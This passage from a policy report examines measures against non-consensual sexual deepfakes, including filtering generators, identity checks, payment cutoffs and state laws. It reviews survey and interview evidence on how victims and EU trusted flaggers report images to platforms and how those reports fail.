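Removal has a big advantage over all of these earlier measures because it affects a specific item that someone has objected to. The earlier measures can prevent far more fakes, but they also affect people who have done nothing wrong.

**Limits on generators.** A company that runs its own generator can change it for everyone overnight, as X did with Grok. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the main opportunity to limit such models comes before release. Kamachee and colleagues report that Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second generation of its Stable Diffusion model. On Civitai, they found 37,075 adaptations of the first generation marked as sexual, but only 186 of the second. The second generation was less popular in general, which explains part of the gap, but it also had only 20 sexual adaptations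 for every 100 ordinary ones, compared with 49 for the first.

One objection to filtering is commercial, since some users abandoned the filtered model and the company appears to have gone back to training on sexual images. Adults may also want to make sexual images with everyone's consent, and a generator that refuses to depict real people will also refuse to draw a cartoon of a president. People with enough skill can retrain a filtered model, and others can use a model from a less careful company. Kamachee and colleagues reply that a barrier doesn't have to stop everybody. They cite research on film and music piracy which found that removing pirate links from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though determined users could still find the files. I find this fairly persuasive for schools, where many of the people making fakes are teenagers with little technical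 skill.

Ding and colleagues read 63 US state laws on intimate deepfakes and found only five that explicitly targeted technology companies or tools. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such images, which might not include a general chatbot like Grok. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and banned websites and apps from offering to "nudify" pictures.

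**Identity checks on uploaders** make it harder to return after a ban and help victims identify someone to sue. The objections are much stronger for ordinary users than for advertisers. An abuse survivor or an anonymous satirist may have good reasons not to give a platform their name, and some people have no suitable documents. Platforms or their contractors can also leak the data. In 2025, a breach at a company working for the chat service Discord exposed identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. Checking only people who pay for adverts or upload at very high volume would avoid most of these problems.

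**Cutting off payment and services.** Many sites that make or share sexual deepfakes depend on a few large companies. Ding and colleagues cite an Indicator audit which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 "nudifier" websites. Pressure from payment companies contributed to Civitai's ban, and MrDeepfakes closed because it lost one provider. Smaller changes to incentives can also work. Medeiros and colleagues found that promotion of one nudifier on Reddit collapsed in October 2025, when the nudifier's operator gave itself the right to end its rewards programme and withdraw users' credits. Some users moved to other apps.

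Operators can accept cryptocurrency or find a less scrupulous host. Cutting off payment also does little about forums where people make fakes for free. Payment companies make these decisions privately, usually without hearing from the people affected. In July 2025, the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid large numbers of adult games, including legal ones, under pressure from payment companies. A developer who loses her income this way may have less chance to appeal than someone whose video YouTube has removed.

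## What complainants and flaggers say in interviews and surveys

Removal statistics leave out anyone who never complains. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. It found that 22.6 percent said someone had taken, created or shared nude or sexual images of them without consent, or had threatened to share them. Only 38.8 percent of those victims had reported it to an agency, the police or a platform.

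### How many victims report?

Another 14.3 percent of victims had told someone informally, 30.9 percent had told nobody, and 15.9 percent declined to answer. Umbach and colleagues count those who declined to answer as non-reporters when they write that 61.2 percent did not formally report. If everyone who declined to answer had formally reported, the reporting rate would be almost 55 percent.

Just 36.3 percent of those who reported said they did so to get the imagery taken down, which is about 14 percent of all victims:

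0.388 × 0.363 ≈ 0.14.

Others wanted the perpetrator punished or identified, or wanted emotional support. In many cases a platform had nothing to remove, because the perpetrator had only made threats or kept the pictures to himself. Digitally altered images were the least common form of abuse in the survey, so the reporting rate for deepfakes could be quite different.

People who stayed silent often mentioned shame or doubts that reporting would help. One Mexican man said he did nothing "so as not to be seen as weak". Those doubts may be justified, since for every action the survey listed, more people who had tried it called it unhelpful than helpful.

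The evidence on deepfakes comes mostly from teenagers. *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, a research summary from the US child-protection group Thorn, reports that 62 percent of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34 percent of victims had done so. The survey included few victims, but the gap is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask people what they would do. Teenagers who tell no adult have to find and complete the takedown forms alone.

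Adults can have other reasons to keep quiet. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes a 23-year-old student, Riya, whose peers circulated explicit images with her face edited in. She wanted legal help, but she doubted the police could identify the culprits and feared a complaint would bring media attention and retaliation.

Calculating a reliable reporting rate for deepfakes requires knowing how many victims there are, and estimates vary widely. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2019 survey that counted any digitally altered sexual image, including threats to share one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a much lower figure from a ten-country survey. For teenagers, Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) gives an estimate less than a fifth of the one in Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*, a news report on a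 George Mason University study.

| Cited or published by | Respondents | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Behind the Deepfake* | 6,109 people aged 16–64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand | Creating, sharing or threatening to share deepfake or digitally altered images | 14.1% |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Over 16,000 people in ten countries | Someone generated intimate images of them without consent | 2.2% |
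| Thorn | Teenagers | Being a direct victim of deepfake nudes | 6% |
| Audacy | 557 Americans aged 13–18 | Someone used AI to make sexual images of them without consent | Over a third |

All of these surveys miss people who don't know a fake of them exists. There may be many such people, because someone can make a deepfake from a public photograph without contacting the person in it.

### Finding the right form

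In 2021 a legal expert reviewed the reporting procedures of 45 platforms, including social networks, pornography sites and five sites devoted to deepfake pornography. *Reporting Revenge Porn* (De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues, 2021) found that only 24 let a user report a particular picture or video. Seven of those had an option that named non-consensual sexual images. On the others, the victim had to choose a general category such as "nudity" or explain the problem in a text box. Reporting one item took up to six steps.

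An expert who isn't in distress will probably find a form more easily than a victim would. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) mentions a separate study in which volunteers also ran into obstacles when they tried to report this kind of abuse.

The largest platforms have improved since then. When Harlan and colleagues tried the procedures on seven services between February and May 2026, all seven offered some way to report without an account. The 2021 figures aren't directly comparable, because that review included obscure sites, some of which deliberately hosted this material.

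Some reporting forms are still poorly suited to deepfakes. Snapchat's main option reads "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which implies a real nude exists. Snapchat also asks victims to report both in the app and through a web form. Reddit prefers reports from people with accounts and doesn't accept screenshots as evidence.

What victims have to show also depends on the service. Google requires that the image shows the person nude, in a sexual act or in an intimate state, that they did not consent, and that they are not currently being paid for it. Meta accepts any one of several signs that there was no consent, such as a hostile caption or a report from the person depicted or someone with the same name. Victims can easily meet Meta's test, but a namesake could misuse it.

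Harlan and colleagues want platforms to take an image down as soon as someone says it shows them without their consent, and to check the claim afterwards. They argue that leaving a nonconsensual image online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful one. Their proposal depends on a good appeals process, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require.

### Reporting the same picture six times

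*Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed account of what happens after a victim finds the reporting form. Its lead author also led the Michigan audit of X. The researchers interviewed 13 American adults between April and August 2025, before platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline. The cases they describe most fully involve real photographs, but someone reporting a deepfake would use many of the same forms.

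One participant's nude photographs had been stolen in a Snapchat breach and posted on sites that specialise in such material. The participant no longer had copies, so they had to find the pictures on those sites and send Google screenshots. They did this five more times when reports failed or the pictures returned. At one stage they were filing reports every two or three days, and a link that Google had removed could be back within 24 hours. Google's records might show several successful removals in such a case, even though the victim's pictures were hardly ever offline.

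Harlan and colleagues warn that a victim who keeps searching for her own images may push them up in search results and recommendations, because her searches can signal interest. TikTok and X hide a reported post from the person who reported it, who may wrongly think it has been removed while others can still see it.

Another participant found a fake Instagram account that used their stolen erotic photographs to solicit sex from their followers. The reporting form made them choose between impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content, though all three applied. They reported the account every day and asked 10 to 15 friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled it for three days.

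Campaigns in which many people report the same account make the figures in transparency reports harder to interpret. If 15 people report one account, the platform may count 15 complaints about one victim. Duplicates could account for some of the reports that platforms close without action. Reddit, for example, took no action on half of the intimate-image reports it received. Repeat reporting seems to be common. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which over half of those who had reported intimate-image abuse got no reply, and 41 percent had reported content more than three times.

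Steps people take to protect themselves can also make it harder to complain. One participant deleted abusive messages on Discord and then found she no longer had the evidence she needed for a report. On Reddit, she couldn't report the man threatening her because she had blocked and unblocked him. Discord moderators also banned her for several days after she reported him for soliciting sexual images from her. When she later complained to Reddit, she described only part of what had happened because she was afraid of another ban.

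Some fakes and stolen pictures fall outside the rules for intimate images. One woman's impersonator reposted pictures of her in leggings and other ordinary clothes to an audience of Muslims from her national community. She had been comfortable with other people seeing the pictures, but not that audience. The TAKE IT DOWN Act wouldn't cover such pictures.

The participants said it took from several hours to two or three years before they could stop reporting, and two were still reporting. Pictures may have remained online even after people stopped, since some deliberately avoided looking for new copies.

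Qiwei and colleagues recruited only people who had at least started a report, some of them through a support organisation. The sample therefore leaves out people who gave up before starting, and it may overrepresent the worst cases. Some participants were recalling events from more than ten years earlier. For these reasons, the interviews are better evidence of how reporting can fail than of how often it fails.

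SVPA, a group that works to prevent sexual violence, got similar results in a second set of US interviews. Every survivor who had formally reported online sexual abuse described the experience as overwhelmingly negative. Survivors often had to sort the evidence and coordinate platforms and agencies themselves. Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026), which seems to describe the same study, reports a sample of 13 people, including ten whose explicit images were shared without their consent.

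### Who can get help

Only a few of the people Qiwei and colleagues interviewed had lawyers. Those few said platforms became far more responsive once a lawyer was involved, and they were relieved to hand over the constant follow-up. But one woman's lawyer needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to learn from Instagram who was sending her photographs to people she knew. Platforms may also respond faster to cases with lawyers because those cases are more serious.

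The paper gives no figures for what participants spent on lawyers or removal firms. Paid removal services advertise to victims, but there is little public evidence on how much people pay them or whether the services get pictures removed faster than victims could themselves.

Few private individuals have an agent or record company to search for fakes and file complaints. In Fontana and colleagues' sample of sexualised Grok images, 22.7 percent of the people depicted were private individuals, 23.9 percent were celebrities, and 25.1 percent were content creators, many of whom also lack professional representation.

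The folk singer Ormella, whose page carried an AI song she had not made, told Time (*AI Slop Is Threatening Musicians*, 2026) that she had enough of an audience for people to listen, "but not enough of a profile that my accounts are really protected". The song got about a thousand plays on its first day, worth only a few dollars to the scammer. An hour of her time spent getting it removed could have been worth more than that.

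No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much time musicians or authors spend policing fakes. The closest evidence is a small test of reporting AI music, described in Dutta's *You may be listening to AI music without knowing it*. Indicator sent Bandcamp five reports about a profile that broke Bandcamp's AI policy, but Bandcamp removed it only after Indicator asked for comment. Spotify and YouTube Music also failed to act on users' reports, and none of the streaming services listed AI content as a reason for reporting. These reports concerned AI music in general, so a named artist complaining about impersonation might have done better.

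### Trusted flaggers

In the EU, a victim might turn to a trusted flagger, whose notices get priority. For *There is literally zero funding* (2026), Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin wrote to all 46 trusted flaggers on the public list in late 2025 and interviewed eight people from the seven organisations that agreed in time. They then held a workshop, mainly because participants wanted to meet each other.

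Gaining the status took one organisation six or seven months and more than 200 hours of work, which is roughly five weeks for one full-time employee. The status came with no extra money. Several participants fitted the work around their other duties, and one said some organisations don't apply because they know they won't be paid.

Each report involves a lot of clerical work. One participant described finding the violation, saving the evidence, writing the report, splitting it into 20, 30 or 60 parts, logging each confirmation email and checking later whether the material was gone. Flaggers have to split reports because Meta accepts only 20 links at a time. Another participant described a platform whose form accepted only ten links and expired after an hour. A flagger with 1,000 links to report would have to submit 50 forms to Meta or 100 to the other platform.

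Before the new system, the first participant's organisation sent reports by email, and platforms reacted to them. The participant suspected that platforms made the process difficult on purpose because removals cost them revenue. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest that platforms may still be working out how to apply the law, but they did not interview any platforms.

Success depended on the type of material. A participant from a consumer and product organisation reported "a very high success rate" with intellectual property, which is "a little more black and white" than political content. A fake album that reuses a label's artwork would probably be as simple to report as other intellectual property, but a cloned voice in a political sketch would be much harder. Removals didn't always last. One participant said platforms had taken down some large pages three times and then restored them.

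Victims also may not find a flagger who will take their case. Flaggers work only in the areas they registered for, and some don't deal with the public. Sekwenz and colleagues don't describe any of the seven organisations as specialising in impersonation.

The researchers also showed participants figures on trusted flaggers from the EU's public database of moderation decisions. "It does not reflect reality," one participant said. Another had sent dozens of reports but thought fewer than ten were in the database. Trujillo and colleagues found a similar gap in YouTube's figures on trusted flaggers.

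Participants could only guess at the reasons. A platform might remove an item reported as illegal but record it as a breach of the platform's terms. Some flaggers also got around Meta's limit by pasting extra links into a text box, and worried that those links would never appear in the official data.

They also disagreed about when to start timing a removal. Some platforms never confirm that they have received a report, and others process reports in batches. If a flagger reports an item on Monday, and the platform acknowledges the report on Thursday and removes the item on Friday, the platform could give its response time as one day while the flagger records four.
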